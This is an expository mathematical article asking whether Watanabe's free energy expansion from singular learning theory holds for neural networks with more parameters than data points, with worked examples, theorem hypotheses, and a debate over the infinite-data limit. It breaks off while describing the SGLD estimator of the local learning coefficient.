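# Do small learning coefficients make Watanabe's free energy expansion valid for networks with more parameters than data?

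## What does Watanabe's expansion say, and why do more parameters than data put it in doubt?

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The statistician Sumio Watanabe founded it around 2000, and neural networks are its best-known application. Its central result is an asymptotic formula for the free energy, which measures how well a model predicted a dataset before anyone tuned its parameters. The formula penalizes a model according to a geometric quantity called the learning coefficient, which can be far smaller than the parameter count used in classical statistics. Watanabe proved the formula for a model with a fixed number of parameters $d$, as the number of data points $n$ goes to infinity. Neural networks often have more parameters than data points, so it is unclear whether the formula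 describes them.

### Prior, posterior and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x\mid w)$, one for each parameter $w$ in a set $W\subset\mathbb{R}^d$. For a neural network, $w$ lists every weight and bias. An unknown true distribution $q$ generates the data $X_1,\dots,X_n$ independently. Before looking at the data, a Bayesian chooses a prior density $\varphi(w)$ over parameters. Bayes' rule then reweights the prior by how well each parameter predicted the data. The result is the posterior, with density proportional to $\varphi(w)\prod_i p(X_i\mid w)$. Its normalizing constant,

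$$Z_n=\int_W \prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model with its prior gives to the whole dataset. The free energy is $F_n=-\log Z_n$. Low free energy means that the data came as little surprise, and Bayesians compare models by it.

The loss of a parameter $w$ is the average of $-\log p(x\mid w)$. The empirical loss $L_n(w)$ averages over the $n$ data points, and the population loss $L(w)$ averages over the unknown true distribution $q$. A network that has memorized its training set can have an empirical loss near zero and a large population loss. Let $w_0$ be a parameter that minimizes the population loss, and let $K(w)=L(w)-L(w_0)$ be the excess population loss. The marginal likelihood $Z_n=\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$ depends on $L_n$, but the learning coefficient depends on $K$, so any proof of the expansion has to relate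 $L_n$ to $K$.

### Why neural networks are singular

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. In a regular model $K$ looks like a bowl around a single best parameter, the posterior tends to a Gaussian, and

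$$F_n\approx nL_n(\hat w)+\frac d2\log n,$$

where $\hat w$ is the parameter that fits the data best. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. The penalty has a simple origin. With $n$ data points the posterior pins each parameter down to a width of about $n^{-1/2}$, so it occupies a prior volume of about $n^{-d/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that volume is $\frac d2\log n$.

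Neural networks violate both conditions. Take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}v_h\,s(u_h\cdot x)$, where $H$ is the number of hidden units, $s$ is the activation function, $u_h$ contains the incoming weights of unit $h$, and $v_h$ contains its $k$ outgoing weights, one per output. If $v_h=0$, $u_h$ can take any value without changing the function. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights, the function depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights. When a best parameter has redundancies like these, the best parameters form curves and surfaces that can cross one another, and the loss around them is not shaped like a bowl.

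### The learning coefficient as a rate of shrinking volume

Singular learning theory replaces the bowl by a question about volume: how much of the prior lies on parameters that are nearly optimal? Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the set where $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. For analytic $K$ and a smooth positive prior, as Levine (2026) sets out in *Math for AI Safety*,

$$V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}\qquad(\varepsilon\to0).$$

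The exponent $\lambda$, a positive rational number, is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m\ge1$ is its multiplicity. The constant $c$ also depends on the model and the prior, but it does not appear explicitly in the expansion. When $\lambda$ is small, the set of near-optimal parameters shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens.

In one of Levine's examples, $K(w)=w^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, the near-optimal set has length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. In another, $K(a,b)=a^2b^2$ on a square, the optimal set is a cross formed by the two axes. The near-optimal area shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the second parameter leaves $\lambda$ at $1/2$ but raises $m$ to 2.

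A case with any number of parameters needs only the volume of a ball. Let

$$K(w)=\tfrac12\left(w_1^2+\dots+w_r^2\right)$$

with $d$ coordinates in total, $r\le d$, and a uniform prior on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. The set $K\le\varepsilon$ is a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in the first $r$ coordinates, and the remaining $d-r$ coordinates roam freely. For $\varepsilon\le1/2$ the ball fits inside the cube, and direct calculation gives

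$$V(\varepsilon)=\frac{(\pi/2)^{r/2}}{\Gamma(r/2+1)}\,\varepsilon^{r/2}.$$

So $\lambda=r/2$ and $m=1$. The total dimension $d$ does not appear in the expansion, even in the constant. For example, if $r=10$, the learning coefficient is 5 whether $d$ is 10 or 10 million.

Singularities can push $\lambda$ below half the number of constrained directions. For a small neural network model with three parameters and $K=(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$, Watanabe finds $\lambda=3/4$, where a regular model of the same size would have $3/2$. Substituting $c'=ab+c$ gives $K=c'^2+a^2b^4$. The two terms share no variables, so their volumes multiply up to constant factors and their exponents add, with $1/2$ from $c'^2$ and $1/4$ from $a^2b^4$.

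The learning coefficient cannot exceed $d/2$ if the prior is positive at an optimal parameter $w_0$ in the interior of $W$. Near such a point the smooth function $K$ has a minimum of zero, so it rises at most quadratically, with $K(w)\le C\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2$ for some constant $C$. The near-optimal set therefore contains a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon/C}$, whose prior volume is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Wang and Yang (2026) accordingly treat $d/2$ as a universal upper bound in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. The bound can fail if the prior vanishes at the optimum. For example, with $K=w^2$ and a prior proportional to $w^2$, the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, so $\lambda$ is $3/2$ instead of $1/2$.

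For a trained network, the quantity of interest is usually local. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$ as the same volume exponent, measured inside a ball around a local minimum $w^*$ of the population loss, where no parameter in the ball does better than $w^*$. The global $\lambda$ is the smallest local value among the globally optimal parameters, because the most degenerate region ends up with most of the near-optimal volume. Although $\lambda(w^*)$ is defined at a minimum of the population loss, the sampling procedure that estimates it in practice starts from the trained point, which has low empirical loss.

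### The theorem and its assumptions

Watanabe's theorem compares the free energy with $nL_n(w_0)$, the total loss of the best parameter on the $n$ data points. The difference $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ equals

$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

The remainder, which is the free energy minus its $n$, $\log n$ and $\log\log n$ terms, converges in distribution to a random variable as $n\to\infty$.

The $\log n$ term comes from the volume law. If the empirical loss equalled the population loss, the integral to estimate would be $\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-s}\,V(s/n)\,ds$. Inserting the volume law gives approximately $c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and minus the logarithm of this is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. The hard part of the proof is handling the difference between $L_n$ and $L$. Watanabe uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolution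 of singularities to find coordinates in which $K$ is a product of even powers. In those coordinates the sampling noise tends to a Gaussian random function, and it only multiplies the integral by a random factor, whose logarithm goes into the remainder.

The hypotheses in Watanabe's 2012 statement are these:

- The parameter set $W$ is compact, with a boundary cut out by analytic functions, and some optimal parameter lies in its interior.
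- The prior is a fixed density, the product of a smooth positive function and a non-negative analytic one.
- The log-likelihood ratio $f(x,w)=\log\frac{p(x\mid w_0)}{p(x\mid w)}$ depends analytically on $w$ and has finite moments of order at least six.
- Near the optimal set, the mean square of $f$ is at most a constant times its mean $K$. Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance. He also assumes that all optimal parameters give the same distribution.

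Several of these hypotheses fail or are doubtful in practice. A Gaussian prior on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ does not have compact support. The widely used ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$, has a kink, so it is not analytic. The variance condition holds when the model contains the true distribution, but Watanabe notes that it fails in general when a singular model does not contain it, and Lau and colleagues call it unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. They also note that the hypotheses are sufficient but not necessary, and that mathematicians can often relax them case by case. None of these difficulties depends on $d$ being larger than $n$, and a network could satisfy every hypothesis and still have a thousand parameters per data point.

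Lau and colleagues obtain a local form of the expansion for the free energy of a ball around $w^*$. The formula is the same, but $w^*$, $\lambda(w^*)$ and the local multiplicity replace the global quantities. It holds if the variance condition holds in the ball and no equally good parameter in the ball is more degenerate than $w^*$. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) uses this local version for models that predict sequences.

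A companion result concerns prediction. Let $G_n$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the Bayesian prediction, which averages $p(x\mid w)$ over the posterior. If the model contains the truth, the expected value of this generalization error is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The expected loss on the next data point equals the expected increase in free energy from adding that point. The $\lambda\log n$ term in the free energy grows by $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\approx\lambda/n$, which suggests an excess error of about $\lambda/n$. This argument is heuristic, because changes in a bounded remainder could be much larger than $\lambda/n$, so the result needs its own proof. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (Watanabe, 2018) proves it for regression with Gaussian noise. For ordinary Bayesian inference with unit noise variance,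 $n$ times the excess error tends to $\lambda$. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) quotes the next correction, $-(m-1)/(n\log n)$, and adds that the role of $\lambda$ in over-parameterized architectures remains poorly understood.

Training loss follows a similar law with one more constant, the singular fluctuation $\nu$, which measures how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. *Dead Directions* (2026) gives the expected training loss as $L(w_0)+(\lambda-2\nu)/n$, up to smaller terms. In a regular model $\lambda$ and $\nu$ both equal $d/2$, so the training loss is $d/(2n)$ below the best population loss and the generalization loss is $d/(2n)$ above it.

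### What $O_p(1)$ means

The symbol $O_p(1)$ stands for "bounded in probability". Write $R_n$ for the remainder. For every tolerance $\delta>0$, however small, there is a bound $M$ and a sample size $N$ such that

$$\Pr(|R_n|>M)<\delta\quad\text{for all } n\ge N.$$

For any probability less than 1, there is a fixed number that the remainder stays below with at least that probability once $n$ is large enough. The remainder does not have to shrink, because $\lambda\log n$ keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger.

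How large are $M$ and $N$? The theorem gives neither. It asserts that they exist for each model, and they may depend on anything that belongs to the model: the dimension $d$, the architecture, the prior, the true distribution. The order of the quantifiers is plain in the careful statement by Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, whose list of hypotheses begins by fixing a dimension $d$ and a parameter set in $\mathbb{R}^d$. With the quantifiers spelled out, the theorem runs:

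*For every model (and so for every $d$) and every $\delta$, there exist $M$ and $N$ such that for all $n\ge N$ the bound holds.*

A bound that is uniform in dimension would run differently:

*For every $\delta$, there exists $M$ such that for every $d$ the bound holds with that same $M$, once $n$ is large enough.*

The ratio $d/n$ tends to zero for every fixed $d$, but it stays at 2 along a sequence with $d=2n$. Even a uniform $M$ would not be enough for a network with $d>n$, because the threshold $N$ could still grow faster than $d$, and then no sample size $n$ below $d$ would reach it.

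Uniformity in dimension is known to fail for regular models. Levine records that their remainder converges to $C-\frac12\chi^2_d$, where $C$ is a constant and $\chi^2_d$ is a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom. The standard deviation of this limit is $\sqrt{d/2}$ for any choice of $C$, so $M$ must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt d$. Singular models have a different limit, and how it depends on $d$ varies by model.

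### When parameters outnumber data

A practitioner has one network and one dataset. Lau and colleagues, for instance, train the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10; the standard versions have roughly 11 million parameters and 50,000 training images, respectively. The theorem covers this network in the limit of infinitely many images. It doesn't establish whether the expansion is accurate at 50,000, and it wouldn't for a model with one parameter either. This limitation is worrying when $d>n$ because there are specific reasons to expect the threshold $N$ to exceed $n$.

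Elementary bounds on the free energy give one reason for doubt. By Jensen's inequality, $F_n$ is never larger than $n$ times the prior average of the empirical loss. Suppose that average is 2.3, about the loss from guessing uniformly among ten classes. Then the free energy of the CIFAR-10 labels is at most about 115,000, whatever the architecture. If ResNet18 were a regular model, its penalty $\frac d2\log n$ would be about 60 million, so the remainder would have to be a negative number of nearly the same size. The formula for training loss would also put the expected training loss about 110 below the best population loss, although a classification loss cannot be negative. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it describes large $n$, and 50,000 is nowhere near large for a regular model of that size.

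The other reason for doubt is the step in Watanabe's proof from empirical to population loss. It requires the gap between $L_n(w)$ and $L(w)$, measured relative to the gap at $w_0$, to be of order $1/\sqrt n$ across the whole parameter set at once. This holds when $d$ is fixed and $n$ grows, but it can fail for networks large enough to fit random labels. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with $2n$ parameters, plus one for each input dimension, can fit any labelling of $n$ points. When a network fits random labels exactly, some parameter has almost no empirical loss but a large population loss, so the gap there is much larger than $1/\sqrt n$. More generally, Wang and Yang trace the $O_p(1)$ term to uniform laws of large numbers, whose usual complexity measures grow in proportion to $d$, and conclude that these arguments do not apply directly when $d$ is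 much larger than $n$.

When Wang and Yang call a ReLU network overparameterized, they mean it is larger than the smallest network able to produce the true function. Such a network can have far fewer parameters than data points, and with $d$ fixed, Watanabe's limit still makes sense for it, apart from the network not being analytic. Results about such networks therefore do not automatically apply when $d>n$.

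Still, $d>n$ does not by itself show that the expansion fails, even if the proof no longer applies. Consider a linear regression with $r=10$ uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, noise of unit variance and true weights equal to zero. Its excess population loss is the sum of squares $\frac12(w_1^2+\dots+w_{10}^2)$. Suppose we add 11 million parameters that the prediction never uses, with the same uniform prior. The prior over each new parameter integrates to one in the marginal likelihood, so the free energy of every dataset is unchanged. With 50,000 data points, the expansion with $\lambda=5$ is therefore exactly as accurate as for the ordinary ten-parameter regression, even though there are more than 200 parameters per data point.

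For the same $d$ and $n, the formula can therefore be useless for the regular model, where every parameter matters, and excellent for the padded regression, where almost none does. Real networks are less clear-cut, because many of their parameters matter slightly, or only in combination with others.

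## How is a small learning coefficient supposed to rescue the expansion?

The standard defence of Watanabe's expansion is that a trained network is more like the padded regression than like a regular model of the same size. If so, 50,000 images could be plenty of data for 11 million parameters.

### The argument in steps

No single source seems to state this defence in full. A reconstruction from several of them runs like this:

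1. Redundant directions cost nothing. If moving a parameter leaves the network's function unchanged, the data don't have to determine it.
2. The learning coefficient counts only the directions that do cost something.
3. In trained networks, $\lambda$ is far below both $d/2$ and $n$.
4. **The missing step:** the size of the remainder, and the amount of data needed before it settles down, depend on $\lambda$ and not on $d$.
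5. So $n$ is large in the sense that matters, and the expansion describes the network even though $d>n$.

Work outside singular learning theory also supports the idea that redundant parameters don't require more data. *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization* constructs deep models whose parameter count grows to infinity while the training set stays as small as a single example. According to the paper, this is possible because the data only have to determine a class of equivalent parameter settings, not one exact setting.

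Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, come closest to making the whole argument. They treat $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters. They point out that someone who trusted the BIC would almost never choose a deep network, because the penalty $\frac d2\log n$ is enormous. They trace this mistake to an approximation that only works for regular models. With $\lambda\log n$ as the penalty, and $\lambda$ possibly much smaller than $d/2$, a large network can have a high marginal likelihood. They claim that this penalty is correct as $n$ grows, but not that the remainder is small when $d>n$.

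The claim that $\lambda$ is small in trained networks is empirical and rests on estimates. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), Murfet said that the absolute values of $\lambda$ measured in language models are most likely not correct.

The missing step is a natural guess from regular models. A regular model with $p$ parameters has $\lambda=p/2$, and the random part of its remainder, $\frac12\chi^2_p$, also averages $p/2$, the same as $\lambda$. This suggests that a network with $\lambda=5$ behaves like a regression with ten parameters, however many it really has. For the padded regression, this guess is exactly right.

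It can't be right in general, because $\lambda$ leaves out too much. Murfet and colleagues work out the case $K(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}c_iw_i^2$, where the near-optimal volume is proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon^{r/2}}{\sqrt{c_1\cdots c_r}}.$$

The curvatures $c_i$ don't affect the exponent, and so don't affect $\lambda$, but they add $\frac12\sum_i\log c_i$ to the free energy. With $r=10$, making every curvature 100 times larger leaves $\lambda$ at 5 and raises the free energy by 23. So no bound on the remainder can depend on $\lambda$ alone. The defence needs another condition that limits constants like these as $d$ grows.

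Wang and Yang accept that $\lambda$ counts only the non-flat directions, but they prove finite-sample bounds instead of relying on the fixed-dimension theorems. Dmitry Vaintrob warns in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the error at finite $n$ could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

### Two million parameters and a learning coefficient of one half

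A small model shows both how the rescue can work and what it requires. Take a linear network with one input, $H$ hidden units and one output. Unit $h$ has incoming weight $a_h$ and outgoing weight $b_h$, so the network computes

$$f(x)=(a\cdot b)\,x,\qquad a\cdot b=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_hb_h.$$

The true function is zero, the inputs have unit variance, and the outputs are pure noise of unit variance. Then $d=2H$ and $K=(a\cdot b)^2/2$. The data provide information only about the number $t=a\cdot b$.

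The near-optimal set $K\le\varepsilon$ consists of the points where $|t|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. If the prior gives $t$ a finite positive density $p_H(0)$ at zero, the prior probability of this set is about $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,p_H(0)$. This is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

To find the density, put independent Gaussian priors with unit variance on all $2H$ weights. For a fixed $a$, the number $t$ is Gaussian with variance $\lVert a\rVert^2$, so its density at zero is $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert a\rVert)$. It remains to average this over $a$. The length $\lVert a\rVert$ follows a chi distribution with $H$ degrees of freedom, and for $H\ge2$ the mean of its reciprocal is $\Gamma(\frac{H-1}2)/(\sqrt2\,\Gamma(\frac H2))$. Hence

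$$p_H(0)=\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{H-1}{2}\right)}{2\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac H2\right)}\qquad(H\ge2).$$

For $H=1$, the mean of the reciprocal is infinite and the density of $ab$ has a logarithmic spike at zero. This is the earlier case of two crossing axes, with $m=2$. With two or more pairs of weights, the spike disappears, and $\lambda$ stays at $1/2$ for any $H$.

For large $H$ the formula gives $p_H(0)\approx1/\sqrt{2\pi H}$. The central limit theorem leads to the same answer, since $t$ is a sum of $H$ independent products with variance one. The free energy, measured from $nL_n(w_0)$ and ignoring sampling noise for the moment, is then

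$$-\log\int e^{-nt^2/2}\,p_H(t)\,dt\;\approx\;\tfrac12\log n-\log\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,p_H(0)\right)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\log n+\tfrac12\log H.$$

Sampling noise subtracts about half a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Its average is $1/2$, whatever $H$ is.

Let $n=1{,}000$ and $H=1{,}000{,}000$, so there are 2,000 parameters per data point. Then $\frac12\log n$ is 3.45 and $\frac12\log H$ is 6.91. The BIC penalty for two million parameters would be 6.9 million, so replacing $d/2$ by $\lambda$ removes nearly all of the error. The coefficient of $\log n$ is right, and the noise is no larger than in a regression with one parameter. Predictions are fine too, because $\frac12\log H$ doesn't change with $n$, and one more data point still raises the expected free energy, beyond the unavoidable noise, by about $1/(2n)$.

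The constant does matter for model comparison. A network with $H=2$ and one with $H=1{,}000{,}000$ have the same $\lambda$ and the same $m$, so the expansion without its remainder gives them the same free energy. But the smaller network's marginal likelihood on this kind of data is more than a thousand times higher.

The extra term comes from the prior. Each added pair of weights spreads $a\cdot b$ over a wider range, which leaves less probability near zero. If every weight has variance $1/\sqrt H$ instead, each product has variance $1/H$ and $a\cdot b$ has variance one for every $H$. The density at zero then tends to $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ as $H$ grows, and the second term vanishes. The table gives the constant that remains after subtracting $\frac12\log n$ in the limit of large $n$, again without sampling noise.

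| $H$ | $d$ | Constant, weights of variance 1 | Constant, weights of variance $1/\sqrt H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −0.23 | −0.57 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.07 | −0.08 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 6.91 | 0.00 |

With the rescaled prior, the expansion works even though the network has 2,000 times as many parameters as data points. $\frac12\log n$ is accurate up to a small random term whose size doesn't depend on $H$.

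### The prior on functions has to settle down

A prior on weights induces a prior on functions, and in this example only the prior on functions matters. When $H$ is large, $t$ is nearly Gaussian with some variance $v$, and the free energy without sampling noise is close to $\frac12\log(1+nv)$. Weights of unit variance give $v=H$, and the rescaled weights give $v=1$.

The rescaling can go too far. If each weight has variance $1/H$, then $v=1/H$. For every fixed $H\ge2$ the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is still $1/2$, and the expansion's $\log n$ term at $n=1{,}000$ is still 3.45. But with $H=1{,}000{,}000$ the free energy at that $n$ is about 0.0005. The prior is already so concentrated near the zero function that a thousand data points hardly change it, and the free energy starts to grow logarithmically only once $n$ passes $H$. So the amount of data the expansion needs grows with the number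 of parameters, even though $\lambda$ stays at $1/2$.

A small learning coefficient can make the expansion valid only if the prior on functions approaches a limit as $H$ grows, and that limit has a finite, positive density near the truth. If the prior keeps spreading out, it adds a constant that grows with $H$. If it collapses onto one function, the expansion becomes accurate only at larger sample sizes.

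Both kinds of rescaling occur in the theory of wide networks. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* traces one line of work to Radford Neal's 1994 paper, which showed that a one-hidden-layer network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process (a Gaussian distribution over functions) as its width goes to infinity. Later work in that tradition multiplies the output by $1/\sqrt H$, which gives $v=1$ in the linear example with unit-variance weights. Mean-field theory, a rival tradition, multiplies by $1/H$, which gives $v=1/H$. The post compares how networks train under the two scalings and doesn't discuss free energy. It says that networks learn new features under the $1/H$ scaling but not in the Gaussian-process limit, so the scaling that suits the expansion here isn't obviously the one that suits real learning.

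Murfet acknowledges that the prior can matter at realistic sample sizes. He told Filan that the prior enters the free energy through a constant-order term, which theorists usually ignore because it stops mattering late in learning. But in his group's experiments on a toy model of superposition, a small network that stores more features than it has hidden units, this term was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes they used.

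The linear example is also unusually favourable to the defence. Every value of $H$ gives the same set of functions, straight lines through the origin, so extra units never help the network fit noise. In a ReLU network, extra units add new functions, and with enough units the network can fit random labels. The defence then needs more than a prior on functions that converges as $H$ grows.

### A bound for deep ReLU networks

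For ReLU networks there is a theorem that limits the coefficient of $\log n$ however large the network is. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, assume that a smaller ReLU network generated the data, with Gaussian noise added to its output. The learner has at least as many layers, and each layer is wide enough to contain a copy of the true network. They prove that

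$$\mathbb E[F_n]\le nS+\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n+C,$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the true distribution, or the loss that even a perfect model would have. If the inputs are bounded or never negative, $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}$ is half the number of parameters in the true network. The best bound comes from the smallest network that realizes the truth.

The proof finds a large set of parameters where $K$ is small. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb E[F_n]$ is at most $nS-\log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, and integrating over a smaller region still gives an upper bound. Nagayasu and Watanabe choose a region where part of the learner copies the true network, with each copied weight within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its correct value. They switch off the redundant hidden units by making their incoming weights and biases negative, since a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Extra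 layers pass the signal along almost unchanged, and the last layer reverses the changes they made. Throughout this region $K$ is at most a constant divided by $n$. Each copied weight contributes a factor of $n^{-1/2}$ to the region's volume, and the redundant weights contribute no power of $n$.

This proves that redundant directions add nothing to the complexity penalty. Unlike Watanabe's original theorem, the proof doesn't require an analytic activation function, and it doesn't need the empirical loss to stay close to the population loss across the whole parameter set.

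Suppose the true network has 10 non-negative inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output. It has 61 parameters, so $\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}=30.5$. A learner with 100,000 hidden units has about 1.2 million parameters and the same 30.5. If the inputs are unbounded and can have either sign, the theorem is much weaker. A negative bias can't keep a unit switched off for every possible input, so the proof has to hold the redundant units' outgoing weights near zero instead. This adds half a unit to the bound for each of the 99,995 redundant hidden units, for a total of about 50,000. (The paper describes this general formula as half the true network's parameter count, but the description only fits the formula for bounded or non-negative inputs.)

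The size of $C$ depends on the smallest value of the prior density on the chosen region and the volume over which the redundant weights can vary. Nagayasu and Watanabe don't track how $C$ changes as the learner grows, but we can estimate it roughly for the example. Each redundant unit has ten incoming weights and a bias, and all eleven must be negative. Under a prior that draws them independently and symmetrically around zero, the probability of this is $2^{-11}$, so each redundant unit adds 7.6 to $C$. With 99,995 redundant units, $C$ is at least 760,000.

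The true free energy may be far lower than the proof's upper bound. A redundant unit with the wrong signs does little harm if its outgoing weight is small, and the proof ignores such parameters. But the theorem bounds only the coefficient of $\log n$ uniformly in the size of the learner. The constant term can still grow with the learner, and the missing step requires bounding that too.

The theorem also assumes that a true network generated the data, which may not hold for real data. Nagayasu and Watanabe observe that their inequality still holds if the learner is large enough to approximate the truth with an error that shrinks faster than $1/n$. If no finite network generates the data exactly, the approximating network would have to keep growing with $n$, which would change both the coefficient and the constant.

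### Exact free energies in linear models

Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior has a closed-form marginal likelihood, so one can check the expansion against the exact answer. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) does this for outputs $y=x^\top B\theta+\text{noise}$, where $\theta$ has $d$ parameters and the fixed matrix $B$ has rank $r$. Only $r$ combinations of the parameters affect the output, and the learning coefficient is $\lambda=r/2$.

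The complexity penalty in the exact free energy is $\frac12\log\det(I+\alpha S_n)$, where $\alpha$ is the ratio of prior variance to noise variance and $S_n$ is a $d\times d$ matrix built from the inputs and $B$. At most $r$ of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Those grow in proportion to $n$ and contribute $\frac12\log n$ each. The other $d-r$ are zero, and each contributes $\log1=0$.

In one experiment, Rao set $d=6$, varied $r$ from 1 to 6, and computed the exact log marginal likelihood at sample sizes from 50 upwards. The slope of the BIC's error against $\log n$ should be $-(6-r)/2$. The measured slope was −2.50 at $r=1$, −1.49 at $r=3$, and 0.07 at $r=6$. With $\lambda$ in place of $d/2$, every slope was between 0.01 and 0.07.

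Another of Rao's comparisons used two descriptions of the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. The exact log marginal likelihoods were −297.53 and −297.76. The BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, which wrongly makes the second description look much worse. The approximation with $\lambda$ gave −293.80 for both, which correctly makes them look nearly equivalent, but the remainder still left it off by almost 4.

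These results confirm the coefficient of $\log n$, but only in experiments where $d$ never exceeds $n$. The exact formula also holds when $d$ exceeds $n$, and it shows when redundant parameters are harmless. Adding columns of zeros to $B$ leaves the penalty unchanged, as in the padded regression, but adding copies of an existing column increases it. With one input and $B$ a row of $d$ ones, the single nonzero eigenvalue is $d\sum_ix_i^2$, so the penalty is about $\frac12\log n+\frac12\log d$ when the variances are one. The extra $\frac12\log d$ is the same as in the $a\cdot b$ model, and shrinking the prior variance to $1/d$ removes it.

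### Is this only a theory of infinite data?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher whose criticism prompted one of Filan's questions to Murfet, doubts that theorems about the infinite-data limit can explain much. Skalse thinks generalization is puzzling only when data are scarce relative to what a network can express. Classical learning theory already guarantees success with unlimited data. If a classifier has VC dimension $D$, the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way, then on the order of $D/\epsilon^2$ examples are enough to bring its error within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. Skalse expects infinite-data theorems about generalization to be weaker versions of results like this.

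That undersells Watanabe's theorem, which gives the exact leading rate $\lambda/n$ for a particular model and truth, while the classical result gives a worst-case bound. But the classical result also gives an amount of data that is enough, and Watanabe's doesn't. Skalse's objection therefore identifies the missing step, which is from $\lambda$ to the amount of data required. If $\lambda$ did set that amount, a theorem about the limit would also describe networks trained on little data.

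Murfet has agreed that one of the main open questions about applying the theory to deep learning is whether the infinite-data limit is the right one. He considers this an empirical question, and has said that the free energy formula worked surprisingly well at fairly small $n$ in his group's experiments. But he objects to calling singular learning theory a theory of infinite data. In the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he distinguishes two idealizations.

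One is the population loss, which nobody observes. Nobody observes the mean of a random variable either, but statisticians who reason about means aren't usually said to be studying infinite data. He adds that most of the difficult mathematics concerns the gap between the population loss and the empirical loss of a finite dataset. That describes Watanabe's proof fairly, although the proof controls the gap only for fixed $d$.

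The other idealization is the expansion in $n$. Murfet grants that at any given $n$ the lower-order terms could outweigh the leading ones. He compares this to the Laplace approximation, which scientists routinely use despite the same uncertainty, and says only experiments can show when such expansions are valid. The comparison supports his case less when $d>n$, because the Laplace approximation breaks down for a regular model of that size.

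Another participant in the discussion guessed that networks usually begin to generalize correctly well before the supposedly lower-order terms become smaller than the leading ones, and was most confident of this for very wide networks. They also argued that experiments are not the only test, because one can work out particular cases. In the $a\cdot b$ model, for example, with unit-variance weights and a million hidden units, the constant term is larger than the $\log n$ term until $n$ reaches a million.

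## How small are the learning coefficients measured in trained networks?

The claim that trained networks have learning coefficients far below both $d/2$ and $n$ depends on an estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced. Computing $\lambda$ exactly is infeasible for a realistic nonlinear network, because the only known method is to resolve the singularities of the loss algebraically. The estimator instead perturbs the trained weights slightly and measures how much the loss rises.

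### The estimator step by step

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$ and record their empirical loss $L_n(w^*)$.
2. Add a Gaussian pull of strength $\gamma$ towards $w^*$. It stands in for the small ball in the definition of the local learning coefficient. Together with the loss, it defines the density
$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$
3. Sample weights from this density by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss on a minibatch $B$ and slightly back towards $w^*$, then adds Gaussian noise:
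$$\Delta w=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[-n\beta\nabla L_B(w)+\gamma(w^*-w)\right]+N(0,\epsilon I).$$
4. Discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute
$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\text{mean sampled loss}-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At $\beta=1$ the density is the ordinary posterior with the pull as its prior, and a smaller $\beta$ gives more probability to weights with higher loss.

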